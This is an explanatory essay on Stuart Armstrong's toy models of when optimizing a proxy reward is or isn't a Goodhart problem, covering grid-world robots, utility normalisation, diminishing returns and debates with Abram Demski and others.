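# When Goodharting is optimal: Stuart Armstrong's toy models of proxy optimization

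## A robot unsure which of two squares pays

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure which tracks something people care about tends to stop tracking it once somebody starts optimizing the measure. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in the 1970s. The measure is a proxy, a simpler or more easily counted stand-in for what people want. The essay *Why Agent Foundations?* illustrates the law with a nail factory. When planners rewarded the factory for the number of nails, it produced enormous numbers of tiny ones, closer to thumbtacks. It produced things more like lumps of steel when they rewarded total weight instead, and neither product was much use for nailing.

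AI researchers worry about Goodhart's law because they often build agents to maximize a reward function, which is a rule that gives a number to each outcome or each turn. The agent tries to make the total as large as it can. Nobody knows how to write down a reward function that captures what people really want, so researchers give the agent a proxy, and a very capable agent can push a proxy much further than any factory manager could. "Goodharting" usually means pushing a proxy, or one candidate goal, to its extreme at the expense of everything it leaves out.

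Goodhart has since applied his law to machine learning. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) models a prediction rule that learns from honest data and is then applied to people who alter their own data, at some cost to themselves. This is the classic form of the law, in which somebody games the measure. The mathematician Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought the AI case was different. In *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* (2019), he wrote that in the ordinary case an owner and a manager both know roughly what the owner wants, but it's hard to measure, so the owner pays the manager by share price. With an AI, the hard part is defining the goal, and the proxy is the AI's own goal instead of a check on its conduct. The designers can therefore give the AI both their best guess at the goal and an account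 of how unsure they are about it. The owner lacks this option because a self-interested manager would only exploit the uncertainty.

In Armstrong's example, a robot crosses a room to reach a flag. It loses 1 point per turn and 100 points for running over a baby. With only those instructions, it steers around the baby and smashes the vases. Suppose instead that the robot treats the baby as one example of the things people don't want crushed, and estimates that one unfamiliar object in six matters, at a tenth of the baby's value. The best route then takes nine turns and crushes two unfamiliar objects, for an expected score of −9 − 10 × (2/6), or about −12.3. The robot can also correct for human overconfidence. If people keep raising their estimate after each accident, from one object in twelve to one in nine to one in six, the robot can predict further increases and use an estimate of one in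 three immediately.

Armstrong concluded that properly accounting for all the uncertainty removes the Goodhart problem. Wei Dai, a regular commenter on the forum LessWrong, asked how this could cover a mistake that nobody had flagged. If a certain kind of computation is terrible, but the designers gave it a value of zero and left no room for doubt, how would the AI work out that they were wrong? Armstrong conceded that this part of the proposal was underdeveloped, but said his main point was that Goodhart can be defeated in certain circumstances.

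Eight months later, in *When Goodharting is optimal*, Armstrong (2019) described a case in which he saw no Goodhart problem to solve. His model is small enough to check by hand. A robot lives on a row of three squares, with L on the left and R on the right. Each turn it can move one square or stay put. Under one candidate reward function, U_L, it gets a reward of 1 for every turn it spends on L. Under the other, U_R, it gets 1 for every turn it spends on R. The robot gives U_L a probability of 50.1% and U_R a probability of 49.9%, and it can't find out more.

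A turn on L is worth 0.501 in expectation, a turn on R is worth 0.499, and a turn in the centre is worth nothing, so the robot should go to L and stay there forever. If U_R is the right function, the robot will never earn any reward. Moving a fifth of a percentage point of probability to U_R would make it stay on R forever instead. This looks like a textbook case of Goodharting, and most people react by thinking that something has gone wrong.

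### Why a U_R-maximizer could accept the deal

Armstrong's defence of the robot is that even an agent that cares about nothing except U_R could endorse this policy, provided it has to judge ex ante, before it knows which function is the more probable. Ex post, once it knows that U_R has come out at 49.9%, it would obviously rather the robot went right. The ex ante argument rests on five premises:

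1. The two reward functions are mutually exclusive, meaning that one always pays zero when the other pays anything. No square serves both.
2. They are equally easy to maximize. L and R are equally easy to reach and pay at the same rate.
3. Each function is as likely as the other to turn out to be the more probable one.
4. The robot can't learn anything further about which function is right.
5. Reward is linear, so the thousandth turn on R is worth as much as the first.

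Now consider how each policy does by U_R. The likeliest-reward policy, which maximizes only the most probable function, keeps the robot on R for good if U_R is more probable and on L for good if it isn't. (In this model, maximizing the probability-weighted sum of the two functions leads to the same behaviour.) A "fair" alternative is to move back and forth between the two squares. A full round trip takes four turns, of which the robot spends two in the centre, earning nothing, and only one on R. The robot could instead stay at each end for a long block of *n* turns before crossing to the other. A round trip then takes 2*n* + 2 turns, and the robot spends *n* of them on R.

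| Policy | U_R per turn if U_R is likelier | U_R per turn if U_R is less likely | Expected, ex ante |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize the likelier function | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Shuttle constantly | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Alternate in blocks of 10 turns | 0.455 | 0.455 | 0.455 |
| Alternate in blocks of 100 turns | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.495 |

Armstrong compares the first policy with the second, and Goodharting earns twice the expected reward. But constant shuttling is about the most wasteful way to be fair, and staying on each square for long blocks reduces the loss to almost nothing. The model therefore shows only that a U_R-maximizer has no reason to insist on fairness, not that fairness sacrifices much reward. This result depends mostly on the fifth premise. If reward is linear, an even gamble between every turn and no turns is worth as much as a sure half of the turns. An agent for whom the first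 turns on R mattered more than later ones would prefer the sure half.

Armstrong points out another oddity. Ex ante, a U_R-maximizer would be just as happy with a robot that maximized the *less* likely function, or one that picked a function at random and stuck to it, because all of these come to 0.5. Only the robot's own beliefs favour the likelier function, and only by 0.501 to 0.499.

In an online discussion in early 2022, one participant found Armstrong's thought experiment strange. Armstrong imagines asking a U_R-maximizer about what another, uncertain robot ought to do, and getting a resounding yes. But a U_R-maximizer presumably just finds paths to the right-hand square, so the participant asked why it would answer questions at all, let alone questions about another robot. The reply was to look at its behaviour instead. If the U_R-maximizer is in a world where it can influence whether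 another robot goes left or right, the argument should still work, given a suitable setup.

This seems right, but it depends heavily on the set-up. A U_R-maximizer free to program the second robot as it liked would make it go right, and collect 1 per turn. It would choose the likeliest-reward policy only if it had to pick a rule that treats the two functions alike, and had to pick it before something like a coin toss decided which function gets the 50.1%. So the agreement Armstrong describes is the kind people reach when they choose rules without knowing which side of them they'll end up on. That kind of agreement is respectable, but it doesn't mean U_R is well served. In the case Armstrong actually describes, the toss has already gone against U_R, and the robot does nothing to increase it.

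### What the fear of Goodharting reveals

Armstrong argues that the robot's behaviour seems bad, despite being fine in the model, because people know things about their own values that the model leaves out. They are uncomfortable because they don't believe that what they care about resembles U_L and U_R. The post's thesis is that fear of Goodharting is information about what people value, and that an agent could use this information if someone provided it.

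Armstrong had worked out an algebraic version of this idea two months earlier, in *All I know is Goodhart* (October 2019). The true utility function U is the sum of a proxy V and an error W. The agent knows V but has only a probability distribution over possible errors. If that distribution is symmetric around zero, so that W and −W are equally probable, the errors average to zero and the expected value of U is just V. The agent should then maximize the proxy as hard as it can, just as it would if the proxy were perfect.

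But people who worry about Goodhart's law usually know more than that, because they expect maximizing the proxy to do harm. In Armstrong's nail example, U is the number of true nails and V is the number of straight pieces of metal. A powerful V-maximizer might make a million pieces of metal and no usable nails, so the error W = U − V would be minus a million. The opposite error, plus a million, corresponds to the utility function V − W, which is twice the number of metal pieces minus the number of true nails. The factory does very well under that function, but nobody has ever wanted to maximize it. W and −W therefore aren't equally plausible, and the symmetry no longer holds.

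The formal condition compares the V-maximizing policy with some default policy, such as leaving the factory alone. To say that maximizing V is harmful is to say that U is higher under the default. Substituting V + W for U and rearranging gives:

E(W | default) − E(W | V-maximizing) > E(V | V-maximizing) − E(V | default)

The right-hand side is how much proxy the agent gains by going all out. It can't be negative, because no policy yields more V than the V-maximizing one. If the default yields a thousand pieces of metal and the V-maximizing policy yields a million, then W has to be more than 999,000 lower under the V-maximizing policy. If W meets this condition, −W fails it, so the remaining errors no longer cancel. The agent should now maximize V plus the average remaining error, which is generally quite different from maximizing V alone. The condition also gets stricter as the agent gets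 more powerful, because the agent can then gain more V. Armstrong concluded that even this seemingly trivial knowledge "dramatically reduces" the effect of Goodhart's law.

A commenter on the post raised a good objection. The condition establishes only that one policy, the one that maximizes V, is bad. If W could be almost any function, its value under that policy gives very little information about its value under others. The agent can look for a different policy that the condition doesn't rule out and that also achieves a very high V in some perverse way. The commenter thought that ruling out every policy that does "too well" on V might help, or might just be a complicated way of telling the agent to stop at good enough. A cheerful reply more or less conceded that a single bit of information can only help so much.

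Another commenter illustrated the gap with an example. Suppose the true utility is x + 2y, but y has always been 10, so nobody has noticed that it matters, and the proxy is x alone. Utility starts at 22, with x at 2. Raising x to 10 raises utility to 30. But x and y draw on a shared pool of 20 units, so each further unit of x reduces y by one. When x reaches 20, y is zero and utility is 20, lower than at the start. With this pool, the agent should have stopped at x = 10. It should never have started if the pool had been fully used from the beginning, and it should never stop if the pool were unlimited. The agent can't work out which of these situations it is in just from knowing that Goodhart's law exists.

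So a modest version of the thesis holds. Fear of Goodharting is evidence about human values, and it breaks the symmetry that would make blind maximization correct, but by itself it gives little guidance on what to do instead.

### What an answer would be worth

Rohin Shah singled out the fourth premise, that the robot can't learn, in his Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research. He noted that the post covers only agents that are uncertain about the true reward function and have no way to find out more. Shah considered it necessary for agents to be able to gather information, and for an agent that can, it is almost always worse to simply maximize the most likely function or the average of them. Armstrong agreed, since an agent in a learning process will get things wrong if it behaves as if it weren't in one.

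In the grid world, the robot expects a reward of 0.501 per turn without further information. If it is told for certain which reward function is right, it goes to the correct square and gets 1 per turn, nearly twice as much. With a thousand turns ahead, it should be willing to sit idle for almost half of them to get this answer. Even if the answer is right only three times in four, the robot does best to follow it and expects 0.75 per turn.

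Two months later, Armstrong's post *If I were a well-intentioned AI... II* (2020) took up the possibility of asking. It is part of a series that imagines a well-meaning but badly informed AI reasoning about its own situation. The agent in the post has learned in training to go through a maze to a red door, which was always the only red thing there. It is then put in a maze where the only door is blue and the only red thing is a window. The agent can't tell from its training whether the goal was to reach a door or to reach something red, because the two always coincided.

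The agent should first visit both places, in an order that depends on the layout of the maze and on which reading is more likely. In training the episode ended as soon as the agent reached the door, so the agent also can't tell whether the reward was for *arriving* or for each turn spent *there*. A reward for each turn seems less likely. But if the episode is still running after the agent has been to both places, only that possibility matters, because the agent has already collected any reward for arriving. The agent is then in the same position as the robot on the grid. If a reward for standing by doors is a little more likely than a reward for standing by red things, the agent should stand by the blue door forever.

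This changes if the robot can ask which function is correct. Armstrong says it would ask, and would give up some reward for the answer, with the amount depending on the relative probabilities of the two remaining functions. If each function gives 1 point per turn, the value of a certain answer per remaining turn equals the probability of the less likely function, which is half a point at even odds and a tenth of a point at nine to one.

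The no-learning case still matters, because an agent may run out of useful things to learn. In the earlier exchange with Wei Dai, Armstrong held that some of the fuzziness in human values would remain even for someone who knew everything about the universe, logic and human brains. An agent that had asked every useful question could therefore still be unsure between two squares. Wei Dai worried that such an agent would spend astronomical resources on values that people might have had but don't. Armstrong thought this could be an acceptable loss compared with the risk of maximizing the wrong thing.

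The designers can also help the maze agent simply by telling it that they fear Goodharting. The post on the grid world ends with a list of conditions under which Goodharting is little to worry about. Armstrong argues that an agent that knows both the list and its designers' fear can infer that its picture of the reward is wrong in one of a few specific ways: the true reward may have diminishing returns, the agent may be giving it too low a probability, or the candidate functions may be on scales that can't be compared.

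## How much weight the right reward function gets

The ideal reward function, the one that captures what people really want, counts for less in the robot's decision than it should if its probability is too low or the reward functions' scales are mismatched. Maximizing one candidate and ignoring all the others is a cruder mistake with the same effect, and Armstrong lists it first.

Suppose a robot assigns probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30% to three reward functions. Option X scores 1 under the first function and 0 under the other two, while option Y scores 0 under the first and 1 under each of the others. If the robot maximizes only the most likely reward function, it chooses X, which has a 40% chance of being worth anything. If it maximizes the Bayesian mix, the probability-weighted sum of all three functions, it chooses Y, because X is worth 0.4 in the mix and Y is worth 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6.

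On the grid, the two policies coincide only because no square gives reward under both functions and both squares give the same reward per turn. If a turn on R gave 1.005 instead of 1, its expected reward would be about 0.5015, against 0.501 for L. A robot following the mix would then go right, while one following the likeliest reward function would still go left. Armstrong thinks the mix is generally better and assumes it from that point on. He also thinks that using only the likeliest function often does little harm, because the average of the candidates is often almost identical to it.

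### When the right function starts at a disadvantage

The ex ante defence of the robot requires that it be equally likely to favour either function. If it favours U_R with probability *q* and maximizes only the function it favours, a U_R-maximizer expects *q* per turn. Alternating between the functions in blocks of 100 turns guarantees 0.495 per turn. A U_R-maximizer should therefore prefer alternation if *q* is below 49.5%, which takes only a slight bias against U_R.

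Armstrong expects the bias to be large. Learning systems often favour simple hypotheses, and a proxy is usually simpler than the ideal function because it leaves things out. One standard rule halves the prior probability for every extra bit in a hypothesis's description. If the ideal function takes ten more bits to write down than a proxy, which is little more than one typed character, its prior probability is 1/1,024 of the proxy's. Evidence could make up the difference only if the ideal function fit it better, but a proxy typically becomes a serious candidate because it agrees with the ideal function on everything the robot has seen so far.

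Armstrong writes that it would be foolish just to be Bayesian in this situation. The designers have to make the ideal function more probable or, as a second best, force the robot to treat the candidates more fairly. In the extreme case, the ideal function isn't among the candidates, so no evidence can raise its probability above zero. Armstrong considers this typical when designers rely on a few simple proxies. He thinks this condition is the hardest on the list to secure.

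*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) formally examines whether simplicity counts against human values. It considers a machine that tries to infer a person's reward function from their behaviour. Because people make mistakes, the machine must also infer a "planner", the process that turns the reward function into behaviour. Any reward function fits the behaviour if the machine pairs it with a suitable planner. The paper argues that choosing the simplest pair is not enough to find the right one.

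Armstrong and Mindermann show that three silly pairs are always about as simple as any pair can be. In the first, the person wants nothing and happens to behave this way. In the second, the person wants only to do exactly what they do, and succeeds perfectly. The third reverses both parts of the second, so the person hates everything they do and always picks the worst available action. Reversing a sensible pair also gives a pair that fits the same behavior and has a description of nearly the same length. For example, a person who wants to be happy and plans fairly well behaves exactly like one who wants to be miserable and plans terribly. If these two reward functions keep equal weight, they cancel out and the robot has no reason to do anything.

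This supports only part of Armstrong's worry. The ideal function is penalized only if the sensible pair is longer than its rivals, which Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture. Their arguments for it are mostly qualitative. A full account of human bias would have to explain, for example, why an irrelevant number seems to distort what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgements about what is rational also differ between cultures, and philosophers have looked for a simple theory for thousands of years without success. All this suggests that the sensible pair is complicated. But human behaviour is complicated too, and the proof doesn't rule out that the sensible pair is the shortest description of it. So simplicity alone won't identify human values, but a thousandfold handicap is a plausible guess that hasn't been proved.

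They propose giving the machine "normative assumptions", such as assumptions about what counts as a mistake, because it can't learn these from observation alone.

### Putting the candidates on one scale

Even when the ideal function has a high probability, a proxy can outweigh it if the ideal function is hard to satisfy. Armstrong's example is giving people genuinely flourishing lives, which is much harder than increasing a variable meant to record whether their lives are flourishing. Suppose the ideal function has a probability of 95% but can't go above 1, while a proxy has a probability of 5% and can reach 1,000. Weighted by probability, the proxy adds up to 50 to the mix and the ideal function at most 0.95. With these maximums, the proxy could add more than the ideal function at any probability above 1 in 1,001.

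This can happen even if the ideal function isn't unusually difficult to satisfy. A robot that considers many candidate functions will find some that are easy to satisfy, and it will put its effort into the ones among these that aren't too unlikely. Armstrong compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winner tends to be whoever most overestimated the value of the prize.

The usual solution is to normalise the functions, rescaling them so that none dominates just because its numbers are larger. If both functions run from 0 to 1, the proxy is worth 0.05 and the ideal function 0.95. Armstrong claims that this removes the problem entirely, but admits that every standard method introduces small distortions.

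"Entirely" seems too strong. Normalisation gives every function the same maximum, but some functions still take less effort to maximise. Suppose that the ideal function has a probability of 50% and fifty proxies have 1% each, all scaled from 0 to 1. One unit of effort fully satisfies a proxy, while the ideal function needs a hundred units, which is all the robot has. A unit spent on a new proxy adds 0.01 to the weighted total, and a unit spent on the ideal function adds only 0.005. The robot therefore satisfies all fifty proxies before it spends the remaining fifty units on the ideal function, which is still much better than spending none on it.

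A reward function's weight also depends on which scale is used. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison* (2018), Armstrong described joint work on this with Owen Cotton-Barratt, Toby Ord and William MacAskill. One of the post's examples is "exponential utilitarianism", a made-up moral theory that multiplies average happiness by two to the power of the population. With ten thousand people, the multiplier has over 3,000 digits, so without normalisation this theory would settle every choice about population size, even though almost nobody believes it.

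The group compared five methods. Each rescales a function so that some measure of the spread in its expected value, across all the policies open to the agent, equals 1.

| What the method sets to 1 | Treats a function and its negative alike | Unaffected by duplicate policies | Unaffected by irrelevant differences between worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Best minus average | No | No | Yes |
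| Average minus worst | No | No | Yes |
| Mean difference between policies | Yes | No | No |
| Variance | Yes | No | No |

Under all five methods, adding an option that nobody would choose can change the decision, and somebody arguing for one function can sometimes gain by misreporting it. Armstrong found no method that was better in every way. The crudest, which rescales each function to run from 0 to 1, had the best formal properties, but he couldn't see why the worst possible outcome should matter so much. He most liked best minus average, which uses the gap between a random policy and the best one. He notes in *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples* that this gap is also how much an agent with no idea of its own utility function would give up to discover it.

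A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* proposed making one dollar worth the same under every function, then spotted a flaw. Suppose money has diminishing returns under one function. The less the agent spends on that function, the more an extra dollar is worth under it. The rule then lowers the function's weight, so the agent spends even less on it, and eventually nothing.

Armstrong's three collaborators later rejected 0–1 scaling. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2020), they argue that equally credible theories should have equal influence on decisions. They imagine Sophie, who has 99% confidence in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% in an absolutist theory that forbids lying. If both theories run from 0 to 1, lying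 to a murderer at the door is as wrong under the absolutist theory as forcing ten billion people into lives of agony is under utilitarianism. This would imply that Sophie shouldn't lie to save her family, even if her credence in absolutism were 0.000001%. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord tentatively recommend equal variance instead, which shrinks the range of theories that sort almost everything into two groups.

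The choice of scaling method can determine what the robot does. Suppose it has a hundred options. The ideal function, weighted at 20%, gives 1 to a single option and 0 to the rest, while a proxy, weighted at 80%, gives 1 to fifty other options. Under 0–1 scaling, the robot chooses one of the proxy's options, by 0.8 to 0.2. Under equal variance, the ideal function's one good option scores about 10 before weighting and each of the proxy's scores 2, so the robot chooses the ideal function's option, by about 2.0 to 1.6. Equal variance therefore favors functions that reward few options, whether they are right or wrong.

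*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) extends equal variance to agents that act over many steps, and includes a case in which an irrelevant option changes the choice. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) proposes replacing the average with a trimmed mean or a median. A median weighted by probability would deal with the proxy that reaches 1,000, because with 95% of the weight on the ideal function, the median is always the ideal function's score, however large the proxy's gets. But a function with less than half the weight may not affect the median at all.

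### Demski's objections

The same thing can happen in a Bayesian mix. Abram Demski made this point in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), six months before the grid world post. He was responding to Armstrong's earlier claim that properly accounting for uncertainty removes the Goodhart problem.

Demski, also an AI safety researcher, starts from the intuition that a weighted sum of nearly right functions is another nearly right function. It may be closer to the right function and withstand more optimization, but Demski sees no reason why it wouldn't eventually fail about as badly. A mix gives the agent some reason to hedge, but the agent will still take an action that scores terribly under one function if it brings a moderate gain under many others.

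He also objects that the Bayesian argument relies on realizability, the assumption that the true answer is among the hypotheses the agent considers. An agent is a small part of the world, so it can't hold a complete model of it. If the truth isn't among its hypotheses, its beliefs may never settle, however much evidence it gets.

Four years later, *AISC team report* (2023) examined this problem. If the agent's beliefs about the true utility function are ideal, its estimate of the chosen action's utility is right on average, and maximizing expected utility is the best it can do. In practice the agent has only an approximation of those beliefs, so the expected utility it calculates is itself a proxy for the one it should have calculated, and Goodhart's law applies to that proxy too. The team doubted that adding further layers of uncertainty would help.

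Demski's third objection applies even if there is a true function and the agent gives it some weight. That weight sets the rate at which the agent trades the true function off against others, but doesn't guarantee it a share of the resources. Suppose the true function has 45% of the weight and its rivals, which all reward the same thing, have 55%. If everything is linear and on the same scale, each unit of resources adds more to the weighted total when it goes to the rivals, so the true function gets nothing. Demski concludes that the true function needs more than half the weight to be guaranteed any consideration. Without normalisation, even that isn't enough, as in the example where a function with 95% of the weight lost to a proxy with 5%.

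Armstrong agreed that the argument needs realizability, but thought he could ensure it by construction. His research programme defines a person's preferences as the output of a specified process, so the right answer is among the candidates by definition, provided the set of candidates is huge. The agent also wouldn't have to foresee every future problem, as long as it would recognise one when it arose.

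Armstrong replied that the one-half threshold holds only if the true function is roughly linear in resources. Suppose the 45% function gets nine-tenths of its value from the first tenth of the resources. Giving it that tenth adds 0.405 to the mix and reduces the other functions' contribution by only 0.055, so the agent will do it. This reply works where people's values have that shape and the agent has been told so.

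Demski accepted that such information reduces the Goodhart problem, but wasn't sure it could remove it completely. He still leaned towards methods that don't need realizability, partly because humans "don't really have a utility function, not exactly", though he added that he hadn't fully absorbed Armstrong's point about construction. He also preferred not to make assumptions about resources. He hoped to use the fact that all the surviving candidates have to fit the same data, which should make it hard to satisfy some while completely failing others, but he didn't think this was quite enough.

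Another commenter argued that the agent would ask for clarification whenever a plausible reward function gave a plan a very low score. Demski answered that asking has downsides, so at some point the agent will stop asking and start optimizing. By then, its candidate functions may give similar scores to familiar plans but different scores to strange ones. When the agent looks for the highest-scoring plan, it may well find a strange one that most candidates score extremely high, and those scores would outweigh any very low ones. Demski mentioned that multiplying the functions together, with their weights as exponents, would always prevent this, because a plan that scores zero on one function would score zero overall. He expected this rule to have problems of its own.

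### Mixing or preparing for the worst

Armstrong returned to the argument in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021), this time starting with a case where mixing the candidate reward functions doesn't help. If every candidate depends only on world GDP and human survival, then so does every weighted sum of them. An AI maximizing such a sum gives happiness no weight, and may push it to any level if that raises GDP. Demski's first objection is right in this case. Armstrong was therefore looking for ways an AI could add new variables as it learned more.

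The mix does much better when the AI knows all the variables and is unsure only which ones matter. Armstrong sorts them into three groups. Some may be valuable, and more of them is simply better. Some may be necessary, such as the existence of conscious minds, and if one of those falls to zero or below, the valuable ones count for nothing. Others may be disastrous when they go negative, as with suffering. For any guess about which variables really belong in each group, utility is:

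(sum of the valuable variables) × (1 if all the necessary variables are positive, otherwise 0) − (sum of e^(−v) for each potentially disastrous variable v)

The AI averages this over all the possible guesses. Suppose two out of ten candidates are necessary, but the AI doesn't know which two. Letting one of the ten go negative then reduces the value from the first group by 20% on average. The AI will take that risk only if doing so raises the total from that group by more than a quarter.

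The AI can get the relative weights wrong without much harm. A disastrous variable at −10 brings a penalty of about 22,000. If the AI gives that variable a tenth of the weight it should have, the penalty is still about 2,200, which is enough to deter it. But leaving the variable out, or putting it in the wrong group, removes the protection completely.

A more cautious designer might tell the AI to maximize the minimum utility across all the guesses instead. Armstrong thinks this sacrifices too much value. If only one of a trillion trillion candidates is necessary, the AI will still act as if they all are, and won't risk any of them for any gain. If one of them is already negative, it will give up nearly everything valuable for a minuscule chance of making that one positive again.

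Armstrong argues that anyone who prefers the minimum must have some reason to think it will work better. Once they state the reason, the designers can ask how bad the problem is and how much they would give up to avoid it, and build the answer into the mix. Armstrong admits that he hasn't fully proved this, and that the comparison was a little unfair because he built the mix with care and then simply took a minimum over its parts. He also allows that people may be too clever when they try to write down all their values, in which case the minimum could be safer in practice.

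A commenter on *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* offered a counterexample in which an opponent places a limited number of landmines to maximize the chance that a vehicle traveling from A to B hits a live one. The mines could go in many places, and every route crosses some of those places. The commenter argued that a driver who can't predict where the mines are needs game theory and has to look for the worst possible distribution, because the opponent will have chosen it. This looks a lot like maximizing the minimum.

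The simplest version has two roads and one mine. A driver who thinks the mine is equally likely to be on either road may as well take the left one every day, and an opponent who notices will mine the left road. Tossing a coin each morning would halve the danger. Building the opponent's reasoning into the probabilities, as Armstrong could suggest in reply, would not give the driver a reason to toss the coin. The driver would have to work out the worst case to get those probabilities, and they would come out at 50% for each road, so both roads would score equally under the mix.

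## Diminishing returns and gains from trade

Armstrong next drops the assumption that reward is linear. In his modified grid, a robot that has already spent *n* turns on a square gets a reward of 1/(log *n* + 1) for the next turn there. With natural logarithms, that reward is 1 after one turn on the square, 0.30 after ten, 0.18 after a hundred and 0.13 after a thousand. The formula is undefined for the first turn, because zero has no logarithm, and the obvious fix is to set that turn's reward to 1.

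Armstrong calls these returns almost linear. This is fair for the later turns, since the reward falls only from 0.126 to 0.116 between a thousand and two thousand turns, but it falls by 70% over the first ten.

Armstrong also gives the robot a discount rate γ below 1, which is equivalent to a 1 − γ chance of the run ending each turn. Without discounting, there is no best policy, because the robot would have to spend infinitely many turns on L before spending infinitely many on R, and it would never get to R.

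Armstrong states that the best policy now visits both squares infinitely often, whatever the discount rate and however lopsided the robot's beliefs, as long as neither function has a probability of zero. To see why, suppose the robot settled on L for good. The reward there would fall towards zero, while the reward for the next turn on R would stay where it was when the robot last left, because the count for R has stopped. If the next turn on L is worth ε, all the remaining turns on L together are worth at most ε/(1 − γ). Crossing to R takes one turn in the centre and then brings a fixed reward. Since ε keeps shrinking, crossing eventually becomes better than staying. The same argument applies to a robot that settles on R.

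Even if the robot goes to R infinitely often, its first visit can come very late. If we ignore the turn lost in crossing, the robot first prefers R when L's reward times p_L drops below p_R, where p_L and p_R are the probabilities of L and R. That happens after about e^(p_L/p_R − 1) turns.

| Belief in U_L / U_R | Turns on L before R looks better | Chance of lasting that long, if 1% of runs end each turn |
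|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 2 | 98% |
| 80/20 | 20 | 82% |
| 90/10 | 3,000 | 1 in 10 trillion |
| 99/1 | 4 × 10^42 | effectively zero |

With a 1% chance of ending each turn, the average run lasts 100 turns, so a robot that gives the two reward functions 90/10 odds will almost certainly never go to R. Returns that diminish this slowly protect a reward function that the robot considers about as likely as its rival, but they do very little to protect an ideal function that starts out less likely, which Armstrong thinks is the usual case.

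### A thousand things people might care about

Returns that diminish faster have a larger effect. Armstrong used such returns in an earlier model, in *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* (2018). The model has 1,005 variables, which all start at zero and can only go up. The AI knows that people care about five of them and about 100 of the other 1,000, but it doesn't know which 100. The AI has a budget of 1,000, and investing *x* in a variable sets that variable to √*x*. Between 1 and 99 of the unknown variables are "stiff", meaning that they need 40 times the investment to reach the same value.

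Armstrong compares three objectives: the mean of the five known variables, the expected mean of all 105 that people care about, and the expected minimum of those 105. With 50 stiff variables, the setup as he describes it gives these levels:

| Objective | Each known variable | Each ordinary unknown | Each stiff unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the 5 | 14.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected mean of the 105 | 8.3 | 0.83 | 0.02 |
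| Expected minimum of the 105 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The first objective produces the classic Goodhart result. The AI puts 200 into each known variable and nothing into the others. Diminishing returns spread effort only among the variables that the objective mentions, so they don't prevent this.

Under the second objective, the AI spends about a third of its budget on the five known variables and nearly all the rest on the ordinary unknowns. Each unknown has a one in ten chance of mattering, so the AI raises it to a tenth of the level of a known variable. The 50 stiff variables together get less than 1 unit out of 1,000. Armstrong still found this unsatisfactory, because people are very likely to care about some of the stiff variables. He also thinks human value is fragile, in the sense that losing one important thing can ruin the rest.

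The third objective includes that fragility. Armstrong reports that when there are few stiff variables, the AI mostly neglects them, on the chance that nobody cares about them. With 40, there is about a 99% chance that at least one matters, and the AI treats all 1,005 variables alike. He wrote that this behaviour "does not feel Goodharty at all."

The stated costs don't quite produce that transition. With a single stiff variable, the AI can raise everything to 0.98. If it ignores the stiff variable, it gets 1.00 with 90% probability and zero otherwise, so it should include that variable from the start. The transition does appear, at almost exactly 40, if a stiff variable costs 1,600 times as much, as it would if the same investment bought a fortieth of the value. At either cost, the AI ends up protecting everything.

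This protection lowers the expected mean, which is the second objective. The even spread scores 0.58 on it, compared with 1.15 for the policy that maximizes it. Whether that loss is justified depends on whether people's values behave like a minimum. Armstrong allows for a soft minimum, which would let the AI accept some less conservative trades. The model differs from the worst-case rule that he turned against in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, because here the minimum is part of what people value, and the AI still averages over its guesses about which variables matter.

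Armstrong acknowledged that the model assumes someone supplies the list of 1,000 variables and that the AI knows whether people want each one to be high or low. Commenters asked about people who notice where the AI is investing and divert the proceeds, and about values that change over time. Armstrong answered that the model handles neither. Another commenter suspected that there would really be too many variables for the AI to take them all into account.

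In the grid world post, Armstrong makes the same point about human values, using friendship and fun as examples. A universe with twice as much friendship and no fun isn't equivalent to an ideal one, and neither is a universe with twice as much fun and no friendship. More precisely, if values were linear, two small changes that cancel out, such as slightly more friendship and slightly less fun, would still cancel out if both were made a million times larger. Armstrong expects that the larger changes would typically make the universe much worse than it was at the start.

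An AI can use this only if it knows roughly how fast the returns diminish. A commenter on the post thought the exact shape might be quite hard to infer, and that a wrong rate could bring back milder versions of the same problems. The commenter also thought that averaging over several possible rates would make things worse, because the functions whose returns diminish slowly reach the largest totals and would probably dominate the average. Armstrong replied that the designers should renormalise the functions.

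A small example suggests that rescaling helps, up to a point. Suppose a robot has 10,000 turns to divide between two squares, L and R, and gives two candidates equal probability. One is worth the square root of the number of turns on L, so its maximum is 100. The other is worth the number of turns on R, so its maximum is 10,000. Without rescaling, the robot spends essentially no time on L. If both candidates are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, it spends 2,500 turns there, which is enough to give the first candidate half its maximum. Rescaling stops the linear candidate from taking all the turns, though it still gets three-quarters of them, and the robot learns nothing about which rate is right.

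### Compromise squares

Even with linear rewards, the robot may choose a compromise if a good enough one is available. Armstrong adds two squares below the original row. The first, LR, pays 0.7 per turn under U_L and 0.5 under U_R. The second, RL, pays 0.5 under U_L and 0.7 under U_R. If the robot assigns 50.1% probability to U_L and 49.9% to U_R, a turn on LR is worth 0.501 × 0.7 + 0.499 × 0.5 = 0.6002, while a turn on L is worth 0.501. The robot therefore goes to LR and stays there. If U_R is the right function, people get half of what they could have had instead of nothing.

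The robot compromises only while it is fairly unsure which utility function is correct. Once the probability of U_L exceeds 62.5%, L has a higher expected value than LR, and the robot goes back to the extreme option.

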